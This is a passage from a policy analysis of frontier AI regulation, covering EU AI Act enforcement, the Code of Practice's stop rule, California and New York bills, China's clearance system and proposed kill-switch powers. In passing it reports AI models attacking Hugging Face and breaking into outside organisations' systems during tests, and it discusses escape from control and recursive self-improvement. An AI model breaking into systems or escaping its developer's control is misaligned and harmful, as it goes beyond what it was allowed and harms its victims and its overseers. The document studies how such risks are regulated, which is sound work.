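Alder could have avoided most of this delay by setting its limit at 50 percent with a margin of 2 points, because the model would then have passed on the second attempt. Samwald and colleagues left "acceptable" undefined, so the Code sets no maximum number of expected deaths or probability of catastrophe. A company can estimate a risk with a single word such as "moderate", although the risk tiers have to be measurable.

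Some rules make it harder for a company to set a loose limit. Its framework must be at least state of the art, so a limit far looser than its competitors' would be hard to defend. The company must also log any change and the reasons for it, and the AI Office sees the unredacted text within days, so officials would notice if Alder raised its limit the week after its model scored 45 percent.

But they would not have to approve the change. Stelling and colleagues gave the whole industry low scores for how well it defines the risk it will tolerate, so a vague framework may still count as state of the art.

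The requirement to define a tier that the model has not reached also constrains companies less than it seems to. A signatory has to describe a level of risk above that of its current model, which is useful for planning, but when a new model reaches that level, the company can add a higher tier and proceed. The constraint depends on whether the company judges its safeguards at each tier honestly.

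Governments can influence the decision to proceed only if the company lets them. The company must state in its framework whether input from outsiders, including governments, affects that decision, and by what process. It could answer that it has no such process.

Under the Code, a signatory must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has good reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. A serious incident or near miss can be such a reason, even if it involved another company's similar model. After the Hugging Face attack, signatories other than OpenAI may therefore have had to check whether their own safeguards against escape were good enough.

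### Breaking the Code and breaking the law

Samwald and colleagues describe the voluntary Code as a guide for showing compliance, but acknowledge that following it is not "conclusive evidence" that a provider has met its legal obligations. The Commission could therefore accept that Alder had followed every measure in the Code and still find that it had failed to mitigate a risk as Article 55 requires.

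A company that breaks the Code hasn't automatically broken the Act, either. If Alder released its model at 45 percent, contrary to its own limit, it would lose its easiest way of proving compliance. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act or failing to cooperate with its officials. To fine Alder over the release itself, the Commission would have to show that Alder had not adequately mitigated the risk, which would again raise the doubt about what Article 55 requires.

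California's SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its framework, whatever the framework contains, while the Code requires a stop rule that has only indirect legal force. A legislator could require a stop rule and make breaking it an offence, but no jurisdiction covered so far has done both.

The Code still has some indirect force, because the Commission judges signatories mainly by it and must take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that had told the regulator in writing that it would not release a model above 40 percent would find it awkward to argue later that 45 percent was acceptable.

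### Who has signed

Most leading Western developers signed the Code when it opened for signature in the summer of 2025. The Commission's first list included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the stop rule.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. None of the large Chinese developers was on the first list of signatories.

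Article 55 requires companies that don't sign the Code of Practice to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers may choose other appropriate methods. Once Europe's standards bodies publish a harmonised standard, companies that follow it will get a legal presumption of compliance, which protects them better than the Code does.

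The disagreement over Article 55 therefore matters most for companies like Meta that refused to sign the Code. Signatories have promised not to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable, whereas Meta could argue that it has mitigated the risk adequately and that the Act does not require it to have a stop rule. The Commission would probably respond by comparing Meta's methods with the Code's. However, Meta had its own stop rule at the end of 2025, which California could enforce.

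### What the Commission can do

The Act gives the Commission several powers over providers, which its AI Office uses in practice.

| Power | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Information requests (Article 91) | Asking for documents and answers | The Commission needs them to check compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Testing the model itself | Documents are not enough, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk |
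| Requests for measures (Article 93) | Asking a provider to mitigate a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Mitigation follows a worrying evaluation, and the other measures must be "necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim measures (2026 regulation) | Keeping a model off the market before a formal case opens | An urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |
| Fines (Article 101) | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | An intentional or negligent breach, or a failure to cooperate |

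The European Commission adopted the rules for using these powers, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), two weeks before enforcement began. The Commission's evaluators can get as much access as the provider's own employees have, including to the source code, the weights and the machines that run the model. They can have the provider switch off its logs so the company can't see what they test.

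The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it has to consider whether they have worked for any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it may make it harder to hire the best-qualified testers, since many of them, like the two outside firms that tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI, already work with the big developers.

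The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request under Article 93. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding.

Suppose Alder ignores its own limit and releases the model on day 60 with a score of 45 percent. Once the Model Report arrived, officials could ask why Alder considers the risk acceptable, test the model themselves, and request its withdrawal. If the danger seemed urgent and Alder appeared to have broken the Act, they could skip most of these steps and order the model off the market at once. Before fining Alder, they would have to send it their preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

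The possible European fine is 3 percent of annual revenue. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion, based on its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four ($68 billion). This is roughly 2,000 times the most that California can fine it for a single violation.

The interim order is the closest thing to a power to stop a release in any of the four regimes, and a developer might challenge it in court. The Commission issued the regulation under two provisions that let it set the arrangements for evaluations and fines. A company could argue that keeping a model off the market is a separate power, covered by Article 93 of the Act, that the Commission can't expand through procedural rules. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it ask for the same result.

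### No approval before sale

None of these powers amounts to a system of approval. A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the EU until regulators have authorised it. An AI company sends in its Model Report and releases the model, which stays on the market unless the Commission acts. Nobody at the AI Office has to read the report before customers start using the model. When the powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate a model before release but has no duty to.

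Opponents of the Utah railway could challenge the Board's permission in court, but Europeans have no such decision to challenge because a company doesn't need permission to release a model. They can complain to the AI Office and hope that it acts. Companies that build products on a provider's model have a formal right to complain, and the AI Act's Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert the AI Office to a systemic risk. The European Commission lists Bengio and Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code, among the panel's members.

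The Commission's ability to use its powers also depends on its staff. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, in June 2026 that 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. Those 40 people have to oversee every systemic-risk model on the European market, so they will probably do most of their work by questioning companies and only occasionally test a model in depth.

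The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 package of proposed amendments to simplify EU digital law, seems to have left unchanged the Commission's powers to evaluate models, request measures and impose fines. Its main change to the AI Act was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems. The implementing regulation of July 2026 treats the Commission's powers as fully in force, and the Commission's spokespeople have done the same since.

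### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the supervisors had been very cooperative until then. Now they expected companies to have their documents ready, and to have signed the Code or found another way to comply with its three chapters. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

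In September the Commission began to talk publicly about withdrawing models. On the 11th, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told journalists that AI providers had to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered it new for the Commission to mention a recall in connection with particular incidents. A week later Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a security test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reported that legal experts questioned how far the EU's powers extended.

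By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in a speech in Dublin that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on loss of control five days earlier.

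The topics Virkkunen named did not include how the companies decided that their risks were acceptable. The requests may still have covered this, particularly in the extra questions on Article 55. If they didn't, the Commission was checking the companies' safeguards but not whether the companies follow the Code's stop rule.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic and could open formal proceedings that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It has not announced a fine, an evaluation under Article 92 or an order to withdraw a model against any provider.

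A case over the summer's attacks would first have to overcome the research exemption in the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, because both attacks happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the incidents as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape. Constantin cites lawyers who doubt that it does.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the attacks as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 supports that argument because it expressly covers risks from a model's development. The companies can answer that Article 55 applies only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them, so it imposes no duties for a model outside that definition, during development or otherwise.

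OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that attacked Hugging Face. If Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, the exemption for models "before they are placed on the market" does not clearly cover it, even though OpenAI was using it in a test. OpenAI might still object that the attack took place in July, before the Commission could impose fines, although the duties had applied since August 2025.

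The Commission also asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation based in the EU. The answer could matter legally, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at Union level, and a company might argue that an attack on a few organisations elsewhere did not pose such a risk. The Commission would then have to persuade a court that a model that escapes its developer's control is a risk to Europe wherever its first victims are.

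## Laws and bills that forbid release when risk is too high

In 2024, California's legislature passed a ban on releasing dangerous models, but the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed one in 2025, but the governor signed the bill only after lawmakers agreed to remove the ban. China requires companies to get clearance before they launch a chatbot to the public, but officials mainly check what the chatbot will say.

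A *release ban* makes it illegal to offer a model to outsiders if its risk is too high, or before a public body has accepted the risk. The European Commission's power to pull a model from the market is not a release ban, because officials can choose not to use it.

### Who judges the risk

Under a *self-applied ban*, the law sets a standard, such as "unreasonable risk", and the developer judges its own model against it. The developer can release the model once it decides the model complies, and a court reviews that decision only if somebody sues. Under an *approval requirement*, nobody may release the model until a public body has cleared it, as with a new medicine.

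The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Alder's testers disagree about whether novices could build a weapon with the model's help. Under a self-applied ban, Alder could launch, and the state would have to prove in court that the risk was unreasonable. Under an approval requirement, Alder would have to convince officials before releasing the model.

Approval would also create an official decision that opponents could ask a judge to cancel, as they did with the Utah railway.

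### What SB 1047 would have banned

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom at the end of August 2024. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, reported that the bill would make companies test large models to check that they don't harm people. The bill would also bar developers from offering a model for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that the model would "cause or materially enable a critical harm".

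Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill covered models that were trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train.

The ban also applied to a developer's own use of a model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A company that gave a dangerous model to all its engineers for everyday work could have broken the law, whereas SB 53 allows this if the company's own framework does. But the exception for evaluation was broad. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, so California could have applied the ban to that episode only by showing that the test was not reasonable. Another part of SB 1047 fits the episode better. It required a developer, before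 training began, to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court for an injunction, which SB 53's penalty section does not provide for. The state could also have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. But the state could have collected these fines only if the violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

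Legislators had softened the bill before passing it. An earlier version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm, but the August amendments replaced this with a duty to take "reasonable care". The final version also listed what a court should consider in judging that care, including how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of companies with similar models.

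### Why California dropped the ban

In his veto message of 29 September 2024, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He did not oppose regulation as such and agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

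These reasons don't explain very well why the ban disappeared. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and puts most of its duties on companies with over $500 million in revenue. If focusing on the largest models gives false security, SB 53 does too. The obvious difference is that SB 53 never requires a company to hold back a model.

The change came partly from a group of experts that Newsom convened after the veto. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill, into a transparency measure based on the group's recommendations. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the group's "trust, but verify" approach. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies had weakened SB 53's safety and liability provisions.

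### New York's ban and the governor's bargain

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from offering outsiders any frontier model whose release carried an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or a model's autonomous conduct. The maximum fines were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's maximums for the cheapest model it covered.

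Descriptions of the ban differ on whether it depended on the developer's own assessment of the risk. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a flat prohibition on deployment that creates the risk. *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), from MultiState, a company that tracks state legislation, describes a ban on releasing a model that "the developer determined" would create it. On MultiState's reading, a company that never reached that conclusion could not break the rule, however dangerous its model was. Cooley's reading is better, because the prohibition in the Act depended on the risk itself and did not mention the developer's opinion.

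An unusual New York procedure lets a governor who dislikes part of a bill agree on changes with its sponsors, sign the original, and rely on the legislature to pass the changes as a separate bill, known as a *chapter amendment*. According to MultiState, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole Act with California's text or to veto it. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then negotiated a compromise that kept some of New York's provisions, including its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

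Hochul signed the original Act on 19 December 2025. In her signing memo, she raised concerns about the Act and made her signature conditional on the changes. She presented the result as a common standard with California. The March 2026 amendment removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

New York therefore dropped its ban when it copied a law that had never contained one. Newsom's objections to SB 1047 affected both states, although New York's legislature voted for a ban after his veto. Hochul signed eight days after President Trump issued an order attacking state AI laws, but she would have had reason to want a common standard even without the order.

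### China's clearance before launch

China already has an approval requirement. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

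The regulator treats a filing as a licence. A company applies to the provincial office, which tests the service and passes the application to the national regulator. The company can launch the service once it appears on the official list, which had 346 services by the end of March 2025. A company that builds its product on a listed model usually goes through a lighter local registration.

A 2024 technical standard sets out the tests the company must run before applying. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of other people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and must show that at least 90 percent of the sampled answers are acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95 percent of a second set of questions, which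 cover topics it is not allowed to discuss. A national standard that takes the same approach took effect in November 2025.

These numbers make China's rule easier to apply than an "unreasonable risk" standard, but they measure a different danger. None of the five groups deals directly with biological weapons or with models that escape control. If Alder's model gave novices real help with a weapon but avoided forbidden political subjects, it could in principle do well on most of the test. The rule also leaves out models that a company uses only internally or for research.

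China shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for permission without closing down its AI industry. It is weaker evidence that officials can judge catastrophic risk, because Chinese officials have mostly been judging speech.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and hand over information such as code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

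That penalty is severe compared with those in the state laws. If Alder skipped the programme and sold its model for 90 days, it would owe at least $90 million. Under SB 53, it might owe at most $1 million if a court counted one violation.

But the bill requires companies only to take part in the tests before release, not to pass them. If the department found that Alder's model could help a novice make a weapon, the bill would not by itself forbid Alder from selling it. It would give the government the finding before release, which no American state law does.

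The bill would also require the Energy Secretary to send Congress, within a year, a plan for permanent oversight. Its options could include nationalising work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Hawley later chaired a hearing on AI risk on 30 September 2026.

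### Delays at the government's request

The US government has held back releases in 2026 without a law that forbids release when risk is too high. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, citing national security concerns that it did not define (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, 2026). The models were Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the concern was their ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5.

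The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" while officials assessed what the model could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

These episodes come closer to an approval requirement than anything in the state laws, because a company held back its model until the government had looked at it. The early-access scheme in the White House order of June 2026 is officially voluntary, but a company that depends on federal contracts and export rules may find it hard to refuse.

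The arrangement has weaknesses as a safeguard. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but decided not to publish it. A developer's competitors, customers and critics therefore can't tell what result would delay a release, or whether officials treat companies equally. Plaintiffs in NEPA cases, by contrast, had a statute and a published study to work from.

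The GPT-5.6 episode also shows that a check on release does little to control what happens inside a company. In the same month that the government allowed the launch, GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for that test, so officials might have learned little about this behavior from assessing the public version.

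### Federal preemption

Through *preemption*, federal law could also override a state ban. In 2025 the House passed a moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it by a vote of 99 to 1.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a proposal to Congress. *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025), from the Governor of California, described the order as a threat to laws that protect the public, including the state's rules on frontier models. By March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to preempt state AI laws. The order cannot cancel those laws by itself, and Cooley notes that they stay in force until Congress or a court acts.

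*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that OpenAI proposed a "reverse federalism" in June 2026. Under this plan, Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. OpenAI would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates frontier models. At about the same time, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan produced a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act.

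None of the three state laws contains a release ban, so OpenAI's plan would make disclosure the most any state could require. California could not pass a bill like SB 1047, even if new evidence of danger persuaded its legislature to. A federal law could avoid this by setting only a minimum and letting states go further, and Newsom has asked Congress to treat California's proposals as such a minimum.

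OpenAI has since moved somewhat closer to supporting government checks before release. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supports giving public institutions the capacity to evaluate models before deployment and calls for government help in "pacing the frontier". A company would still be free to deploy after such an evaluation unless the law attached a consequence to the result.

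### Whether anyone can measure the risk

Supporters of a ban must first show that someone can measure the risk well enough to act on it. Tests for some dangers are fairly good. Testers can compare novices who use a model with novices who have only a search engine, as Alder did, and count how many simulated networks a model breaks into.

Other dangers are much harder to measure. OpenAI acknowledged in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. A ban that depended on such a measurement would have been no clearer than OpenAI's framework.

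Even a good test would block many safe models if few models are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90 percent of the dangerous ones and 10 percent of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it would flag 4.5 dangerous ones and 9.5 safe ones on average, so about two-thirds of the flagged models would be safe.

The ban could still be worth it. If a dangerous model had a one in ten chance of causing $10 billion in damage, releasing it would cause $1 billion in expected damage. Blocking all 14 flagged models would prevent $4.5 billion in expected damage, so the ban would pay off if blocking each model cost less than about $320 million on average. A few weeks of extra safeguards and retesting might well cost less than that, but abandoning a leading model for good would probably cost much more, so imperfect tests justify delays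 more easily than permanent bans.

A ban also discourages thorough testing in a way that disclosure doesn't, because a bad result would block the launch. Executives would have a reason to choose easy tests or stop looking for risks, much as Judge Kleinfeld feared that officials would pick friendly report-writers. Outside testers help only if they are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. A ban would increase that pressure unless someone other than the company chose the auditor.

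### Whether a court can decide what is unreasonable

Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act defined "unreasonable risk," and critics complain that a company can't know in advance what it means. But courts often apply similar terms. In a negligence case, a jury decides, without a numerical limit on risk, whether a driver or doctor took reasonable care.

Chemical regulation is a closer comparison. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the US Environmental Protection Agency restrict chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk". After ten years of work, the agency banned most asbestos products in 1989. A federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, largely because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to make the risk acceptable.

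In 2016 Congress told the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering costs. It also required the agency to make a finding on each new chemical before anyone could manufacture it, which made "unreasonable risk" the test for approval. The phrase can therefore work as a legal standard, but only after legislators decide which factors count.

The AI bills left that question open. Suppose Alder's model had a one in a thousand chance of helping to cause a catastrophe but would also speed up research on new drugs. A judge might call the risk reasonable after weighing the benefit to drug research, but might not if they considered only the danger. Alder could not tell which view a judge would take until after it released the model.

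Developers also have good reason to fear hindsight, because after a disaster, the risk that caused it will look unreasonable to almost any jury. An approval requirement avoids this problem by having a regulator decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, but the regulator needs enough skilled staff to decide before the model is out of date. Legislators could also make a self-applied ban less uncertain, for example by writing Alder's 40 percent limit into a regulation that officials update every few months.

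### Whether developers would stop anyway

A ban on releasing dangerous models would add little if companies reliably held them back, and there is some evidence that they do. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, although no statute required it to. The Council on Foreign Relations credits the model with finding more than ten thousand software vulnerabilities in networks that people believed were highly secure.

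By June, though, Anthropic had newer models in use, including Mythos 5, and the Commerce Department told the company to restrict them. One company's choice to withhold one model temporarily is also weak evidence of what its competitors would do with the same finding.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI, argued the opposite at Hawley's hearing. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he said Anthropic and OpenAI are racing each other to build AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and are trying to get there by automating AI research. He isn't a neutral witness, since he resigned from OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly. But his account fits the Future of Life Institute's July report that four companies had weakened their promises to pause.

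The think tank IFP (2026) reports that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a slowdown. A company that expected to stop on its own would have less need to ask for this. The requests suggest that many insiders want to be able to slow down but think a company that did so alone would fall behind its competitors.

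This is probably the best argument for a ban, since a rule that applies to everyone removes the disadvantage of stopping first. The argument is weaker for a rule that applies to only some competitors.

### Whether a ban would only move the release

Moving its offices would do little to help a developer avoid a state ban, because anyone who sells in California must obey California's rules for sales there, and few large companies would give up that market. A state has less power over releases elsewhere. New York's amended Act covers only models with some link to the state, and MultiState thinks this limit could protect the Act from a claim that it regulates commerce in other states. A ban with the same limit would stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model in New York but not in New Jersey.

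Foreign developers are harder to regulate. If an American ban delayed a company by two months, a Chinese competitor could use the time to catch up. According to Kuang (2026), *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, President Trump cites competition with China as a reason to speed AI up and has dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". China's clearance rule would not make up for the ban's limited reach, because it mostly concerns content. Once a company anywhere publishes the weights of a dangerous model, no state ban can keep people from downloading them.

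But a delay can still be useful even if a competitor later releases a similarly dangerous model. OpenAI argues that cybersecurity has a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can use new AI to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same abilities. If that is right, two months in which only defenders had a model would be valuable. The benefit is smaller for biological weapons, since nobody can fix the weaknesses in people's immune systems in two months.

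IFP proposes that the United States use its AI talks with China to agree on guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways to verify them. Such an agreement would answer much of the objection, but negotiating it would take longer than passing a state law. In the meantime, a ban works best against risks from models that only a few American companies can build.

### California's proposals since September 2026

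The summer's attacks led California to reconsider parts of SB 1047. On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend, by 16 November, how the state could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on their safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Kuang notes that Newsom had vetoed some of these measures two years earlier. The order put no duty on developers, and CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) stressed that it only asked experts to consider a shutoff and did not require one.

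Four experts advised on the report, and the state published it on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out its main ideas:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing through training, development and deployment.
- Companies would have to prepare ways of shutting their models down, and officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
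- The state would have the power to cap *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes a shutdown power for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, although its headline suggests a release ban. That power is closer to the EU's power to withdraw a model than to SB 1047, because it would be used after the danger had appeared.

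None of the recommendations the article lists would make a developer wait for a state official's approval before releasing a model. Mandatory standards could still hold back a release if legislators wrote a maximum level of risk into them. The report addresses the problem of friendly auditors by asking the state to license auditors and to consider assigning them to companies itself.

The report drew warm reactions, but its supporters did not all describe the same plan. In Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, but the state's summary lists only a proposed power to cap such self-improvement, which a future governor might never use. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on incident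 reporting and "real shutdown authority" after he takes office in January 2027.

Before then, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Rob Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session. Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* described it as a way to keep safety in step with innovation, and CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) called the bill's limits "speed limits".

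*California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (Focal News, 2026) gives the fullest account of a bill that would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories. Each would publish a monthly report on its most advanced models, including how much computing power it spent on safety work and on improving capabilities, and independent evaluators would check the report. The bill would cap the share of computing power a laboratory could devote to recursive self-improvement and require it to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every three months.

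| Measure | Release | Training | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom's order (September) | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Expert recommendations (November) | Mandatory testing, and shutdown in an emergency | Mandatory testing, and a possible cap on self-improvement | A possible cap on the use of self-improvement |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (December) | No limit reported | Cap on the share of computing power for self-improvement | Wait before a new model may help to train others |

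The bill's mandatory waiting period, which SB 53 lacks, would leave time to examine a model before anyone relied on it to build the next one. The bill would come closer to NEPA's timing if it also required the company to finish an assessment during the wait, but the reported terms do not include that requirement.

The bill would also apparently let a laboratory sell a new model to the public while it was still waiting to use the model in its own research. This makes sense if the model's main danger is that it speeds up AI development. But if the model helps novices make weapons, the bill would delay its use in the laboratory's research, which is less dangerous than public release.

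Reports of the wider package differ. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, along with safety standards and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems. A moratorium would stop all of this work for a time, while the cap Focal News describes would let part of it continue. A shutdown plan would apply to a model already in use, so it would not affect whether a company could release one.

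The proposals are at an early stage, and committees may change them substantially. California's constitution generally bars either house from acting on a new bill for 30 days after its introduction, so the first hearings will probably be in January, when Becerra takes office.

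## Evidence that assessment or publication has changed releases

Even where no law forbids a release, a bad finding can stop or change it by altering what the developer expects to gain or lose. Birch, the fictional company whose framework requires only a meeting, might hold its model back because its executives fear bad press. Real companies have held models back, or changed them, after worrying test results. It is much harder to show that a disclosure law contributed to those decisions.

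### How disclosure could work without a ban

Publication may have its largest effect before anyone reads the report. Executives who know they must publish a summary of their weapons-risk tests might add a filter shortly before the deadline so that the summary looks better, much as agencies under NEPA revise projects before the public sees them. Good evidence would be a dated internal record in which managers changed a launch and gave publication as the reason. Without such a record, researchers could compare companies that must publish with similar ones that needn't. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a company that redacts a document to keep the full version for five years, so the Attorney General could later learn what the managers knew. Those files wouldn't show what the managers would have done without the law.

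Customers and investors may react too. A hospital might refuse to buy a model with weak safeguards, and an investor might worry about lawsuits. This would count as evidence only if sales or the share price fell after a particular disclosure and the company then delayed a release or strengthened its safeguards. With AI, a bad finding often also advertises the product. A factory gains nothing by announcing that it emits benzene, but a developer that rates its model High in cybersecurity is also telling security firms that the model is good at their work.

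SB 53's supporters mostly intend its disclosures for lawmakers. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. A statute or official order that relied on a report compelled by the law would be evidence that disclosure had influenced policy. California's proposals since September 2026 don't qualify, because they followed attacks that became public without SB 53. New rules would also come too late to change the release of the model in the report.

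Plaintiffs can also use published findings in lawsuits. To prove negligence, they usually have to show that the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a transparency report describing the danger would help. A company's lawyers might therefore tell executives to fix a problem before publishing it, or to describe it as vaguely as the law allows. A complaint that quoted a required report, followed by a safer launch at the same company, would be decent evidence that publication had changed a release. California's case against OpenAI relies on a gap between what the company published and what it told investigators, but the state filed it only in November, and no release has visibly changed because of it.

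### What staff can report

Employees learn of a finding before customers, investors or lawmakers do. According to *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, California law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53 to the government, but only the safety staff whom SB 53 calls "covered employees" are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

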